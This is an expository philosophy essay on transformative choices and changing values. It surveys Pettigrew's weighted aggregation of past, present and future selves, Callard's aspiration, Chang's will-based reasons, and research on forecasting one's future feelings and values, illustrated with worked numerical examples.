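Even when a person only learns new facts, her later wishes can be a bad guide. The 2008 blog post *Desire Reflection* describes a lottery in which a $1 ticket gives a 50 per cent chance of winning $1,000. Someone without a ticket has a 0.0001 chance of winning because of an administrative error. A woman sensibly buys a ticket, then forgets whether she did. If she learns that she has won, she will hope she didn't buy one, because she would then have $1,000 instead of $999. If she learns that she has lost, she will also hope she didn't, because she would have saved a dollar. She can know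 all this in advance and still be right to buy the ticket.

Arntzenius argues that standard causal decision theory, which assesses an act by what it would bring about, satisfies his weaker principle. A causal theorist can explain what goes wrong in the lottery. The later self takes the prize as given and asks what else she would like to be true. She should ask whether she would have won without a ticket, and she almost certainly would not have. Trusting a better informed self is sensible only when that self is answering the question the chooser faces. Parents who are glad they had a child may be making the lottery player's mistake, because they take the child they already love as given.

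### How much objectivism assumes

Pettigrew rejects the objectivist solution because it requires too many facts about value. Most people agree that the destruction of the world would be worse than a scratch on somebody's finger. But objectivism also requires facts about whether physics is a better career than music, whether a life among books is better than one in the countryside, and whether health matters more than education. It must also be a fact how much better one is than the other, since expected utilities depend on the sizes of the differences. Franklin's two charities are hard for an objectivist to handle because most people doubt that there is any such fact about them.

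The idea that desires follow beliefs about goodness also faces a formal objection. Many philosophers think David Lewis proved it inconsistent with the standard theory of rational belief and desire. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that his proof relied on a condition that is itself inconsistent with the version of the theory he assumed. The paper also refutes every version of the idea on which goodness has only two levels, so that things are simply good or not. That refutation doesn't count against the objectivist formula, which allows as many levels as there are numbers.

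Objectivists could answer Pettigrew's complaint by saying that the correct utility function differs from person to person. Then there need only be a fact about whether physics or music would be better for Blandine, given her talents and temperament, not about which is better in general. Such a fact is much easier to believe in, and people often speak as though they had discovered one about themselves. But the formula still requires an exact figure for how much better it would be. A defender can also reply that the numbers are an idealization, as they are everywhere in decision theory, and that rough facts would make the theorem roughly true. Pettigrew allows that a more liberal objectivism is possible if a person's values need not fit a single utility function.

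A defender could also be an objectivist about some values and not others. This would preserve the friend's argument about serfdom, since few people would say that the young man's opinion of the serfs and the one he would form after living among them were equally good tastes. It would help Dana less. She could trust her later self on whether she had been wrong to think that children are dull, or that a career is the only serious use of a life. But if, even after learning all she could, she still had to decide how much her work should matter compared with a child, her position would be like Franklin's, and the mother's answer would have no better claim to be true than her own.

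## The view that all of a person's values should be weighed together

Dana's present values and the values she would have as a mother might be equally reasonable, with no fact about which are correct. She could then look for a choice that is fair to both, as a family might when it disagrees about where to go on holiday. Pettigrew defends a view of this kind in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, where he argues that a person should decide by a weighted average of her past, present and future values.

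### Getting the most of whatever one will value

A simpler way to include every self is to score each moment of a life by what the person values at that moment. This is the rule that would have Aneri join the police. Pettigrew thinks it handles some choices well. In his example, a friend offers on Monday to bring him a tub of ice cream on Friday. He prefers lemon sorbet early in the week and dark chocolate at the end, so he should ask for chocolate. His basic values need not change during the week, since he always wants pleasure from food and only the source of the pleasure changes.

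Someone could describe every change of values like this. Aneri would always want to be in situations she approves of, and joining the police would only change which situations those are.

But Pettigrew doubts that a person really values something if she would happily abandon it to get more of what she would value afterwards. The rule also gives Chinara no reason to write her novel, because she would finish it only after she had stopped caring about it.

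Chinara's problem disappears if each self scores the whole life and not just its own moment. While she is writing, she highly values a life in which she finishes the book, and that value counts even though she finishes it later. Pettigrew accepts this version because it is the special case of his view where every self has equal weight. He also allows unequal weights, so Aneri can count her present values more heavily.

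### A person as a group of selves

Pettigrew describes himself as a collective made up of selves with different values. He finds similar ideas in Hume and, on some readings, in the Buddhist doctrine that nobody has a single unchanging self. His present self decides for the collective until the next self takes over. Since its decisions affect the later selves, he thinks the present self must take their values into account, though it may give its own more weight.

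He averages only the utilities. Dana can rely on her present credences because all her selves seek the truth, but a later self with different values could call it unfair if she ignored those values.

The aggregate utility of an outcome is the weighted average of the utilities that a person's past, present and future selves assign to it. If she has n selves in a state s, then:

U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)

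Each weight α lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. As in fine-graining, the description of a state includes the utilities she will have in it. She then calculates expected utility in the usual way, using these aggregate utilities and her present credences.

Pettigrew supposes that conservation work is worth 5 to Aneri now and police work is worth 3. Her values will not change if she goes into conservation, but if she joins the police, police work will be worth 10 to her.

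| | Aneri now | Aneri later, in that job |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the police | 3 | 10 |
| Working in conservation | 5 | 5 |

As a police officer she would value conservation at only 1, but this number plays no part in the sum. Only the selves who exist in a life score it, and a conservation officer never acquires a police officer's values. Suppose that Aneri ignores her past selves and gives weight a to her present self and 1 − a to her later one. Then:

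Aggregate utility of joining the police = 3a + 10(1 − a) = 10 − 7a

Aggregate utility of conservation = 5a + 5(1 − a) = 5

She should join the police only if 10 − 7a is greater than 5, which means a must be below 5/7, or about 0.71. If she weighs both selves equally, joining is worth 6.5, so she should join. If she gives her present self a weight of 0.8, joining is worth 4.4, so she should choose conservation. If a is exactly 5/7, she may choose either.

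The figure of 10 seems too high for the story, because the police job suits her later values only very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. If the figure were 5.5, joining would be worth 5.5 − 2.5a, and she should join only if a were below 0.2. So a small gain in fit justifies a large change of values only if she gives her present values very little weight.

With Dana's earlier figures, having a child is worth 4a + 12(1 − a), or 12 − 8a. This is more than the 10 she gives to staying childless only if a is less than one quarter.

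### Putting different selves on one scale

Dana's numbers originally allowed comparisons only within a row, between one self's utilities for different outcomes. Averaging also requires comparing utilities between selves, and it is not obvious what such comparisons mean.

The method of Frank Ramsey and of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern measures how strongly a single self wants things by the risks she would take to get them. Her worst outcome is given a utility of 0 and her best a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the third outcome has a utility of 0.7. But the 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the fixed points of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. If we halve all the utilities of Aneri's later self, they represent that self's preferences just as well, but joining the police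 is then worth 3a + 5(1 − a), which is never more than 5.

We might insist that every self's worst outcome gets 0 and its best gets 1. Pettigrew objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining ever worse tortures. Each new torture becomes the outcome that gets 0, which raises the values of the outcomes above it, so a lemon ice cream becomes more valuable to Michael because he has imagined a worse torture. The economist John Harsanyi suggested instead that one person could imagine being each of the others and compare their situations. Aneri would have to imagine herself as a police officer with a police officer's values, and Paul denies that people can do this when the change is transformative.

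Another option is to look for a preference that stays the same. Aneri will presumably still prefer chocolate to vanilla ice cream after police training. If a police life with chocolate is better than an otherwise identical one with vanilla by the same amount for her earlier and later selves, their utilities use the same unit. But we still don't know where the later self's zero is. Adding 5 to all the later self's utilities would raise the police job from 10 to 15 but leave conservation at 5, because the later self doesn't exist in the conservation life.

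Pettigrew solves this by comparing the change in an outcome's value with a difference that Aneri already knows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a police job is worth 3 to her now if it is near her family and 1 if it is far away. She might judge that police training would raise the value of the job near home by as much as being near home adds now. Her later self would then value that job at 5. A similar judgement about another outcome would fix the scale completely. Because Aneri only compares differences, she never has to say how strong any desire is in absolute terms.

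An experienced police officer who remembers her old values could plausibly make such judgements, but Aneri has to make them before she joins. She could ask serving officers how much their values had changed and spread her credences over their answers, but small errors would matter. If the police job will be worth 7 to her rather than 10, joining is the better choice only if the weight on her present self is below 0.5, rather than below 0.71.

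### Why an average, and which weights

Pettigrew argues for averaging on the ground that a group's combined values should be no further from its members' values than necessary. One of Dana's two selves gives having a child a value of 4, and the other gives it 12. A combined value of 13 would be further from both than 12 would. Every number from 4 to 12 is a weighted average of the two.

The same holds for several outcomes at once. In Pettigrew's example, three friends assign these utilities to the cinema and darts: Omar 3 and 6, Pepijn 8 and 9, Quentin 6 and 3. Someone proposes 6 and 1 as the group's values. This cannot be right, because 6 and 4 would be closer to all three friends' utilities. Pettigrew measures closeness by the squares of the differences, as in ordinary geometry, and defends this choice with five conditions that a measure of distance should meet. Given that measure, a theorem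 shows that a proposal has an alternative closer to every member if and only if it is not a weighted average of the members' utilities.

The theorem does not favour any particular weights. If Dana gives all the weight to her present self, the result is still a weighted average, so someone who thinks present values should decide could accept the argument. Pettigrew finds it plausible that no single self should always get its way, since a person whose present self always did could move away from her present values only when those values already favoured doing so. But according to Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew's only rational constraint on the weights is that they add up to one. Beyond that, Pettigrew asks only which weights are more or less reasonable.

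Burri reports two of his suggestions. The first is that a person should give more weight to selves she is more closely connected to psychologically, through shared memories and similar values. This keeps her from dropping her values as soon as others would be easier to satisfy. The second is that she should also give weight to past selves if she is now justly benefiting from their sacrifices. If Blandine had saved for years for music school and could now spend the money on a physics degree, her old wish to be a musician would deserve some weight, even though she no longer has it.

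If connection determines the weights, then the more motherhood would change Dana, the less her later self counts. But she would be a mother for decades, which could be counted as one later self or as many. Suppose that each later self has half the weight of her present self. If she counts one later self, her present self has two thirds of the total weight and she should stay childless. If she counts ten, her present self has one sixth and she should have the child. Both counts divide up the same life, so anyone who uses the method also needs a rule for counting selves.

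### When a finer description changes the answer

Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which may be a biography of the president or a political drama set in the city. Staying at home is worth 0 to both. Maura values the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and is 75 per cent confident that the film is the biography. Noni values the drama at 3 and the biography at −5, and is 75 per cent confident that it is the drama. The outing is therefore worth 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1 to each of them, and since the average is also 1, they should go.

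Now suppose they average their utilities for each kind of film. The biography gets (3 − 5) / 2 = −1, and so does the drama, so they should stay at home whichever film it is. Pettigrew takes the problem from Matthias Hild, who showed that the verdict can keep switching as the description gets more detailed.

Pettigrew gives a version for one person, who is deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie. He thinks she is equally likely to be an introvert or an extrovert. Adopting her has a utility of 2 for him either way, and not adopting always has a utility of 1. Five years after adopting, he would be 75 per cent confident that she has one temperament and would have come to prefer it, giving life with a child of that temperament a utility of 6 and life with a child of the other −10. After ten years, he would either be certain that she has that temperament and give it a utility of 2, or be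 75 per cent confident that she has the other, again with utilities of 6 and −10.

If the outcome is described only as his becoming Sophie's parent, it is worth 2 to him at every stage. At five years, for example, it is worth 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × (−10) = 2. Its aggregate utility is therefore 2, whatever the weights, and he should adopt her.

A finer description also includes what Sophie is really like. The table gives his utilities for life with her as she really is, averaged with equal weights. The last two columns give two sets of credences, with the expected aggregate utility of adopting at the bottom of each.

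| His opinion of Sophie | Utility now, at 5 years and at 10 | Average | Pettigrew's credences | Credences if he learns only from true evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the truth, then is certain of it | 2, 6, 2 | 3.33 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Leans towards a falsehood, then is certain of it | 2, −10, 0 | −2.67 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Leans one way, then the other | 2, 6, −10 or 2, −10, 6 | −0.67 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
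| **Value of adopting** | | | **0** | **2** |

With Pettigrew's credences, adopting scores 0 and not adopting scores 1, so he should not adopt Sophie after all. But these credences imply that if he becomes certain about her temperament, he is as likely to be wrong as right, which is a strange thing to expect of evidence. If he expects to learn only from true evidence, he will never become certain of a falsehood, and adopting is worth 2 on the fine description as well.

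So the Sophie example works only if he expects to be badly misled. But the difficulty remains for selves whose opinions he has abandoned. Suppose he had Maura's credences and tastes when he was younger and has Noni's now. If he gives his two selves equal weight, the film is worth 1 on one description and −1 on the other, even if he expects no misleading evidence.

Pettigrew replies that there is one right level of description, which is detailed enough that no past, present or possible future self would change its utilities on learning more. The kind of film matters to both Maura and Noni, so they should include it in the description, which means they should stay at home. They can leave out the number of stars in the universe. Pettigrew chooses this level because he thinks a group should combine its members' reasons rather than their conclusions, and Maura and Noni agree about going only because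 each expects a film that the other would hate. Dana would find the reply harder to apply, because she would have to list everything that any of her possible selves might care about, including things that have not occurred to her yet.

### The later self as a stranger

Paul objected to fine-graining that a person who relies on other people's reports becomes alienated from her own decision. Pettigrew accepts that if this is a good objection, it probably applies to his view too. It may even be stronger against his view. Dana could say that she consulted the survey of parents to find out what would satisfy her, but when she averages, she gives weight to values she does not hold and may be unable to imagine holding, much as she might consider a stranger affected by her choice. Pettigrew's reply to Paul, that the survey is evidence about Dana's own utilities, explains how she can predict a mother's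 values but not why those values should count now.

To support this view, Pettigrew compares a person's selves at different times to a group of people. He thinks it can be rational to adopt a child without currently wanting to, just as it can be rational to vote against one's own narrow interests for other people's sake. But other citizens exist however Dana votes, whereas the mother she would become will exist only if Dana has the child. If Dana stays childless, there will be no mother to complain that Dana ignored her. Fairness may explain why Dana should consider the mother's wishes if she is going to become one, but it is less clear that fairness gives her any reason to become one.

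Burri's main criticism is that the method gives little practical guidance. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando expects that when he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign up now to give it to charity. But whether signing up has the higher aggregate utility depends on the weights, and Fernando may rationally choose weights that favour either option. The method does rule out some choices. If police work were worth 3 to Aneri now and only 4 later, no weights would justify it over conservation. Burri accepts that the method can provide this "quality assurance", but finds that disappointing in a theory meant to help people deliberate.

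Psychological connection would favour Fernando's present self, and so the charity. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but knows that she will prefer the charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to the portraits. Burri thinks that Fernanda could reasonably give her retired self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's method allows this, but it equally allows her to buy the portraits. Burri still recommends the book to people who want practical guidance, because she doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better.

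## The view that new values are worked towards or committed to

On the views discussed so far, Dana makes one decision, using numbers to represent what she values now and what she would value as a mother. Some philosophers think this misdescribes how people come to have new values. They say Dana could gradually learn to care about something, or commit herself to one of two lives, and so help shape what she ends up valuing.

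### Learning to love classical music

Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, describes Bill, who has never been a fan of classical music. He takes a music appreciation class, listens to a piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. He doesn't expect music to help him relax or to impress anybody, and his efforts take time and money away from things he already cares about. He could say he is doing this for the intrinsic value of music, but that would sound unconvincing because he does not yet appreciate that value.

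Callard calls this aspiration. Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, she thinks that valuing something involves believing it is good, responding to it emotionally, seeing it as a source of reasons, and feeling that these responses are warranted. Callard believes opera is valuable, but it doesn't matter much to her, and her friends would be baffled if she travelled to Germany to hear some. Bill starts out with a similar attitude to symphonies but is trying to change it.

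Callard contrasts Bill with people who change themselves to serve values they already have, a process she calls self-cultivation. She was a vegetarian when she visited relatives in Hungary, where every meal contained meat. She decided that a good guest should eat what her hosts cooked and enjoy it, so she tried to acquire a taste for meat. She already valued hospitality, so she knew from the start what the change was for. Bill has no such value to appeal to, and by his present preferences the subscription is probably a waste of money.

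Callard argues that an aspirant can still be rational because he acts on a proleptic reason. In her paper *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), she says that someone who acts on such a reason knows that her appreciation of a value is defective and feels the need to improve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Callard's 2018 book *Aspiration*, which describes the aspirant as having only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp" of the good she is after. The aspirant's reason is provisional, since part of it appeals to her as she is now and part depends on a value she cannot yet appreciate properly.

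Suppose that in October Bill goes to concerts partly because he likes the friend who goes with him, and partly because he suspects that his friend hears something he is missing. By January he can follow a theme through a whole movement, and he is annoyed with himself when he loses it. By summer he would happily go alone. If asked why he goes, he would give a better answer at each stage, although he has been trying to do the same thing throughout.

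This makes the change rational while it is under way, because Bill can make mistakes and correct them. He might notice that he enjoys only the tunes he already knows, and ask his teacher what to listen for. His standard is an appreciation of music that he knows he lacks, and neither his old preferences nor his future ones could provide that standard on their own. Unlike Dana with her table, he never has to decide which set of preferences should count.

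Callard expects a stubborn critic to deny that there is any such middle ground. On the critic's view, either Bill already appreciates music a little, and his later love grows out of this just as her taste for meat grew out of hospitality, or he doesn't, and the change merely happens to him. Callard answers with the example of university students. If teachers produced the change, students would be in the position of small children, and adults shouldn't be treated that way. If students were like customers buying a car, they would know what they wanted before they arrived, but many of Callard's students had never heard of philosophy until they got to university. Curiosity can't explain what they do either, since people can be curious only about what they already know is there to be learned.

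The example is good evidence that people work towards values they cannot yet describe, but weaker evidence that they need a special kind of reason to do so. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical essay on Callard's book, contrasts partiality with prolepsis and asks why the music student might take her class. One possible, quite ordinary answer is that people she admires love this music, which gives her evidence that she would love it too, much like Mary's evidence about the Mystery Closet. Callard could reply that this explains why the student enrols but not how she comes to care about music for its own sake. That seems right, and it suggests that testimony and aspiration can explain different parts of the process.

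Callard thinks parenthood is less abrupt than Paul suggests. Prospective parents often spend a lot of time thinking and learning about it, so the moment of decision is "embedded in a longer transformative journey." She therefore rejects Paul's claim that it is not rational for people who cannot have children to grieve. A woman who has worked towards motherhood for years and then cannot have children has lost something she had already begun to grasp.

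Dana's case still differs from Bill's, because he can practise on real symphonies and she has no child of her own to practise on. Paul could say that looking after a niece is only preparation, and that Dana would learn the most important things all at once. Dana is also not aspiring to care less about her work. Callard says that someone who expects a job to make her cynical will take it only if the good she can do outweighs that drawback. Dana could treat her fading interest in work in the same way, but she would have to weigh it against a value that she only half understands.

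### Sudden discoveries and bad aims

Aspiration does not cover every change of values. According to Callard, a person changes herself only if she changes because she sees a reason to be different. Saul, in the New Testament, had neither wished to become a Christian nor worked towards it before his conversion on the road to Damascus, so he is one of Ullmann-Margalit's converts rather than an aspirant.

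Some unexpected discoveries fit this view. Callard went to university to study physics and changed to classics. She did not experience this as breaking off her education, though she did when she later left a doctorate in classics for one in philosophy. She thinks undergraduates can aspire before they have any particular aim, because universities offer them many subjects and don't yet expect them to be good at any. So an aspirant can be surprised by what she finds if she has put herself where such surprises are likely. Someone overwhelmed by a string quartet overheard through an open window has not yet aspired to anything, but he might start to when he goes looking for a recording.

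The harder question is whether a person could aspire to bad values. Imagine a young man who admires the members of a violent gang. He thinks they are brave, and he is ashamed of his own squeamishness. He seeks out the older members and tries to feel the contempt for outsiders that comes easily to them. He knows he doesn't yet fully appreciate their way of life, and he wants to. His effort feels to him just as Bill's feels to Bill.

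Callard's essay assumes that the changes she discusses are all for the better, and she says she argues elsewhere that the distinction between aspiration and self-cultivation makes sense only for such changes. So the young man who is recruited by the gang is not an aspirant. But he cannot find this out by examining his own reasons, and Bill cannot be sure that he himself is an aspirant either. If a person has a proleptic reason only when the value is real, then Callard needs something like the objectivist's facts about value, at least for the case of the gang. If a sincere effort to appreciate something is enough, the recruit is as rational as Bill. The first option seems better, but then aspirants need an independent way to tell better values from merely different ones.

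### Making a commitment when reasons run out

Ruth Chang thinks people can change themselves by choosing, without a long period of learning. *Transformative Choices* (Chang 2015) distinguishes choices that lead to a transforming event from choices that are themselves transforming. An operation restored part of Mike May's sight after 43 years of blindness, and what followed transformed him. By contrast, when a Hollywood plastic surgeon chooses to give up her luxurious life and volunteer as a doctor in a war zone, the choice itself may change who she is before she leaves.

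Chang thinks that ordinary decision theory can deal with transforming events but has a problem with transforming choices, because it assumes that choosing something cannot create a reason for it. She rejects this assumption by distinguishing two sources of reasons. If Dana's daughter wants a toy, the fact that it would make her happy gives Dana a reason to buy it. This is a given reason, because it does not depend on Dana's will. If Dana has also committed herself to her daughter's interests, the commitment makes the same fact a reason for Dana in a second way. Chang calls this a will-based reason.

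A person can settle a choice with will-based reasons only when her given reasons run out. This happens mainly when the options are on a par, meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang tests for equality by improving one option slightly. Suppose Dana finds that neither having a child nor staying childless is better for her. If they were exactly equal, the offer of a part-time nanny would make having a child better. It might well not, in which case the options are on a par. A utility function cannot represent parity, because if two options have the same utility, any improvement to one raises its utility above the other's.

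Dana could then decide as follows:

1. She compares the two lives as far as her given reasons allow, and finds that they are on a par.
2. She commits herself to something distinctive about being a parent, such as the bond with a child.
3. Her commitment creates a new reason to have a child.
4. Taking all her reasons together, she now has most reason to have one.

She has already changed, because she used to be someone for whom the two lives were on a par. If she had a child because all her friends were doing so, Chang would say that she had drifted, and if she picked an option arbitrarily, that she had "plumped" for it. She might still be transformed in either case, but the change would be something that happened to her.

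The obvious objection is that people could give themselves a reason to do anything. G. A. Cohen, arguing against a similar view, imagined a Mafioso who gives himself most reason to shoot his enemy in the kneecaps just by choosing to do it. Chang replies that given reasons always come first. If having a child would make Dana suicidal, no commitment could make it the right choice, and the Mafioso has strong given reasons not to shoot. This reply works only if the Mafioso's given reasons include his enemy's interests regardless of what he wants, but Chang means her account to be neutral about where given reasons come from. She also uses the example of the painter Gauguin, who left his wife and children to paint in Tahiti, but it is hard to believe that his given reasons had run out.

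Chang distinguishes justifying a choice from making people stick to it, though someone might suspect that commitment does only the second. There may be a rule that people should follow through on their choices unless they have a reason not to, but it would apply even to someone who had plumped. Commitment is supposed to add a reason that can settle what a person should do. In *Voluntarist Reasons and the Sources of Normativity* (2009), Chang uses such reasons to explain why rational people differ so much in what they have most reason to pursue.

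But Dana had no more reason to commit to one life than to the other. If the two lives are still on a par tomorrow, nothing in Chang's rule about given reasons prevents her from committing to the other one. So her new reason is only as stable as her will, at least until she acts on it. Once she has a child she needs that reason less, because Chang holds that having a child gives a person reasons to look after it, even if she had it by accident. Dana's commitment justifies having a child only in a weak sense, since she would have been equally justified in committing to a childless life. Chang could accept this, because she would expect it when options are on a par.

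Dana must also know that her options are on a par. Paul would say that she cannot, because she does not know how valuable being a mother would be. Chang replies that people can value such experiences roughly, since Dana can be sure that having a child is better than being slowly dismembered without anaesthetic. That is true, but she needs a much narrower estimate to know that her reasons have run out. Chan (2016), in *Religious Experience, Voluntarist Reasons, and the Transformative Experience Puzzle*, applies the same kind of reasons to religious experiences, which she thinks are especially hard to dismiss as cases of ordinary uncertainty. If she is right, a person could rationally choose or avoid such an experience by an act of will even when evidence is of little help.

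### Acting on existing commitments

Other philosophers would tell Dana to look at the commitments she already has. McQueen (2017), in *Choosing to be changed*, describes Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is deciding whether to volunteer at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She cannot know what it would be like or how it would change her. But she values being a doctor and helping people in need, so she has a good reason to go. McQueen argues that a person's practical identity, meaning the values, commitments and social roles that make up her sense of who she is, gives her reasons for as long as she endorses it. For example, someone who misses a football match to comfort a bereaved friend goes because that is what a good friend does, not because she has compared how the two evenings would feel.

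Dana could ask herself in the same way whether she values family life and caring for people, or solitude, travel and her career. McQueen thinks Paul's appeal to revelation can play only a small part in a choice like this, because a person should often be able to give reasons that the people affected, including her partner and, eventually, her child, could accept.

Reuter and Messerli's *Transformative decisions* (2018) presents data suggesting that subjective value often plays only a minor part in how people make such decisions. This counts against Paul's claim that people ordinarily decide by imagining their future experience, though it doesn't show that they are right to decide in another way.

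The experience might change a person's practical identity too. McQueen asks why someone choosing now should care that her values may later change in ways she can neither predict nor control. On McQueen's view, that person can act with integrity by being true to what she cares about today. This is a good answer for Julia, but Dana has some idea of how she would change, and the man who feared becoming boring knew exactly how he would. If a person can predict the change, ignoring it needs a further defence, and McQueen's view then looks much like the view that present values should decide. McQueen's view does have one safeguard that the other lacks. If Parfit's nobleman had believed in serfdom, he might have found plenty of reasons for it in his role as a landowner, but he could not have expected his serfs to accept them.

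Dana's practical identity may also support either choice, since she loves her work and might value family life too. In such cases, McQueen allows a liking for new experiences, or resilience, to break the tie. Marcus Arvan had proposed resilience in 2015 as the best general answer to Paul. He argued that people who cannot know how an experience will change them can still become better at coping with whatever happens, in ways that sustain their well-being.

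Resilience matters most when things go badly. In Pettigrew's example, having a child had an expected utility of −0.8. Suppose that resilience would raise the worst of the three possible values from −12 to −8:

Expected utility of having a child = 0.3 × (−8) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −2.4 + 1.8 + 1 = 0.4

Having a child is now worth more than staying childless, which was worth 0. But resilience might also improve the worst versions of a childless life, and if it improved both options equally, it would not help Dana choose.

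McQueen objects that nobody should marry or have a child in order to become more resilient. That is true, but Arvan's advice, as McQueen quotes it, is to become resilient in order to cope with the outcome. However, this advice doesn't distinguish coping with a change from being improved by it. If the nobleman lost his ideals and settled cheerfully into life as a landowner, his well-being might not suffer, but the young man who signed the document would still have been horrified.

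## How far a change of values can be foreseen

Arvan's advice about resilience is for people who cannot tell how an experience will change them. Whether Dana is one of them is disputed. In a commentary on Paul's book, McCoy and Ullman accept most of Paul's argument and interpret her as holding that nobody can correctly predict such a change. Critics who assign credences to their own utilities reject that claim.

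The views also require different amounts of foresight. If Dana decides by her present values, she has to predict what her life as a mother would contain and then judge it by those values. If she averages the values of all her selves, she also has to know how strongly she would want each thing as a mother.

### Forecasting feelings

If people cannot imagine a new kind of experience, they should be worse at predicting how it will make them feel than how a familiar one will. Mathony and Messerli (2022) tested this in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*. Affective forecasting means predicting one's own future feelings. In a typical study, researchers ask some participants how happy they expect to be after an event, such as a football match, and ask others after the event how happy they are. Most people overestimate how strongly and how long events will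 affect them.

Mathony and Messerli started with the 84 studies in an earlier review by Levine and colleagues and dropped those that did not fit, including roughly 30 per cent that were about particular emotions instead of general happiness. They kept four studies of events that were both epistemically and personally transformative, with 926 participants, and 44 studies of events that were neither, with 4,104 participants. They give serious illness as an example of a transformative event.

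They measured the error in each study by its effect size, which is roughly the gap between predicted and reported happiness divided by the typical spread of the answers. They ignored the direction of each error, so that overestimates and underestimates in different studies would not cancel out, and gave larger studies more weight. The average error was 0.71 for transformative events and 0.70 for other events. A further test indicated that any difference between the two was smaller than 0.24, the smallest effect they had found described as clinically relevant in the psychological literature. They concluded that people forecast badly in both cases, and that the transformative nature of an experience does not explain the difficulty.

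If that is right, Paul cannot single out choices like Dana's on the grounds that imagination is unreliable. Someone who distrusts Dana's forecast of motherhood should equally distrust a fan's forecast of how he will feel after the match.

The result calls for caution because four studies are very few to represent all transformative experiences, and the statistical test does not correct for this, since it is based on the number of participants, which is in the hundreds. Most studies of this kind also compare the average forecast of one group with the average experience of another. Suppose four prospective parents predict happiness ratings of 8, 8, 4 and 4, but their actual ratings are 4, 4, 8 and 8. Each is wrong by 4 points, but both averages are 6, so the comparison shows no error. This is close to the failure Paul describes, in which parents differ widely and nobody can tell beforehand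 which kind of parent she will be. Averages could also hide errors in football fans' forecasts, but someone who has watched a hundred matches probably knows how he will feel after a defeat.

Levine and colleagues also argued that the usual procedure exaggerates forecasting error, because participants may think they are predicting their feelings about the event, whereas the later question asks how they feel in general. Mathony and Messerli reply that this doesn't matter, because they are only comparing two groups of studies. But if the procedure accounts for much of the error in both groups, the two groups could look alike even if people are worse at forecasting transformative events.

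A larger problem is that predicting happiness is different from predicting values. Mathony and Messerli use happiness as a proxy for subjective value, citing passages where Paul connects the two, though they admit that this step is sensitive. Even if it is sound, Dana could correctly predict that she would rate her life at 7 out of 9 as a mother, and still not know whether the child, a new job or no longer caring about promotion would make her content. She could also predict her values correctly while misjudging how happy she would be. The man who feared becoming boring predicted what he would care about as a father, and he could have done so while expecting to be miserable.

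The mother also gives her rating after the change. If she has come to expect different things from life, her 7 may not mean what Dana meant by a 7. Studies of affective forecasting therefore provide some evidence about how pleasant Dana would find motherhood, but very little about which outcomes she would prefer as a mother.

### Reasoning from familiar things

People may forecast new experiences about as well as familiar ones because few experiences are completely new. Suppose a man at a market sees a yellow grape for the first time. He has liked nine of the ten kinds of grape he has tried, but only half of all the kinds of fruit. Cognitive scientists can model his reasoning with a hierarchy of categories, with kinds of grape inside grapes, grapes inside fruit and fruit inside food. He infers from the yellow fruit's shape that it is a grape, and since grapes taste much alike, he should be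 almost 90 per cent confident that he will like it. If he did not recognise the kind of fruit, he would have to rely on his record with fruit in general, and he should be closer to 50 per cent confident.

In such a model, the hierarchy can gain new branches at every level. The man can give some probability to the thing being a new sort of grape, fruit or even food, so he does not need a complete list of fruits beforehand. The further up the new branch starts, the less he can predict from experience. He may also like or dislike trying new things for its own sake, and he can act on that preference even when he has no idea how the thing will taste. This preference resembles Paul's revelatory value, except that the man weighs it along with everything else.

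Dana can place the more familiar parts of motherhood in such a hierarchy. Villiger reports that several philosophers think people can roughly imagine most transformative experiences this way, with exceptions such as becoming a vampire or seeing red for the first time. But the model predicts how well a new thing will suit a person's existing tastes. It explains how the man can judge a strange fruit. It would have to be extended to predict that eating the fruit will make him stop liking grapes.

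### Forecasting one's own values

In *The end of history illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson measured the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, and asked them how much they had changed in the past ten years, how much they would change in the next ten, or both. At every age, people thought that they had changed a lot and would change relatively little. A typical 30-year-old predicted less change by 40 than a typical 40-year-old remembered since 30.

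The pattern has two possible explanations. People may underestimate how much they will change, or they may exaggerate how much they have already changed. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of their past selves, when ideally the researchers would have recorded predictions and waited to see whether they came true. According to Live Science's *You May Not Recognize Yourself in 10 Years*, the researchers checked these memories against data from 3,808 people who had filled in personality questionnaires in 1995–96 and again in 2004–05, and the measured change was nearly identical to the change that participants in the new study remembered.

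This answers Jarrett fairly well for personality but not for values, which are what matter to Dana. A questionnaire about how outgoing someone is does not show whether she correctly remembers how much she cared about her career at 25.

Later studies of personality disagree about whether people underestimate how much they will change. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* reports that people aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but expected no further change over the next ten. A meta-analysis had found that openness rises until adolescence and then stays level until old age, so their forecast was reasonable on average. But on the same evidence, a 35-year-old who remembers being less open at 25 is probably mistaken, so part of the illusion may be in how people remember their past selves. *Personality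 traits are less stable than people think* cites robust evidence that traits continue to develop throughout life, although people tend to expect their personalities to stay relatively fixed while their well-being changes.

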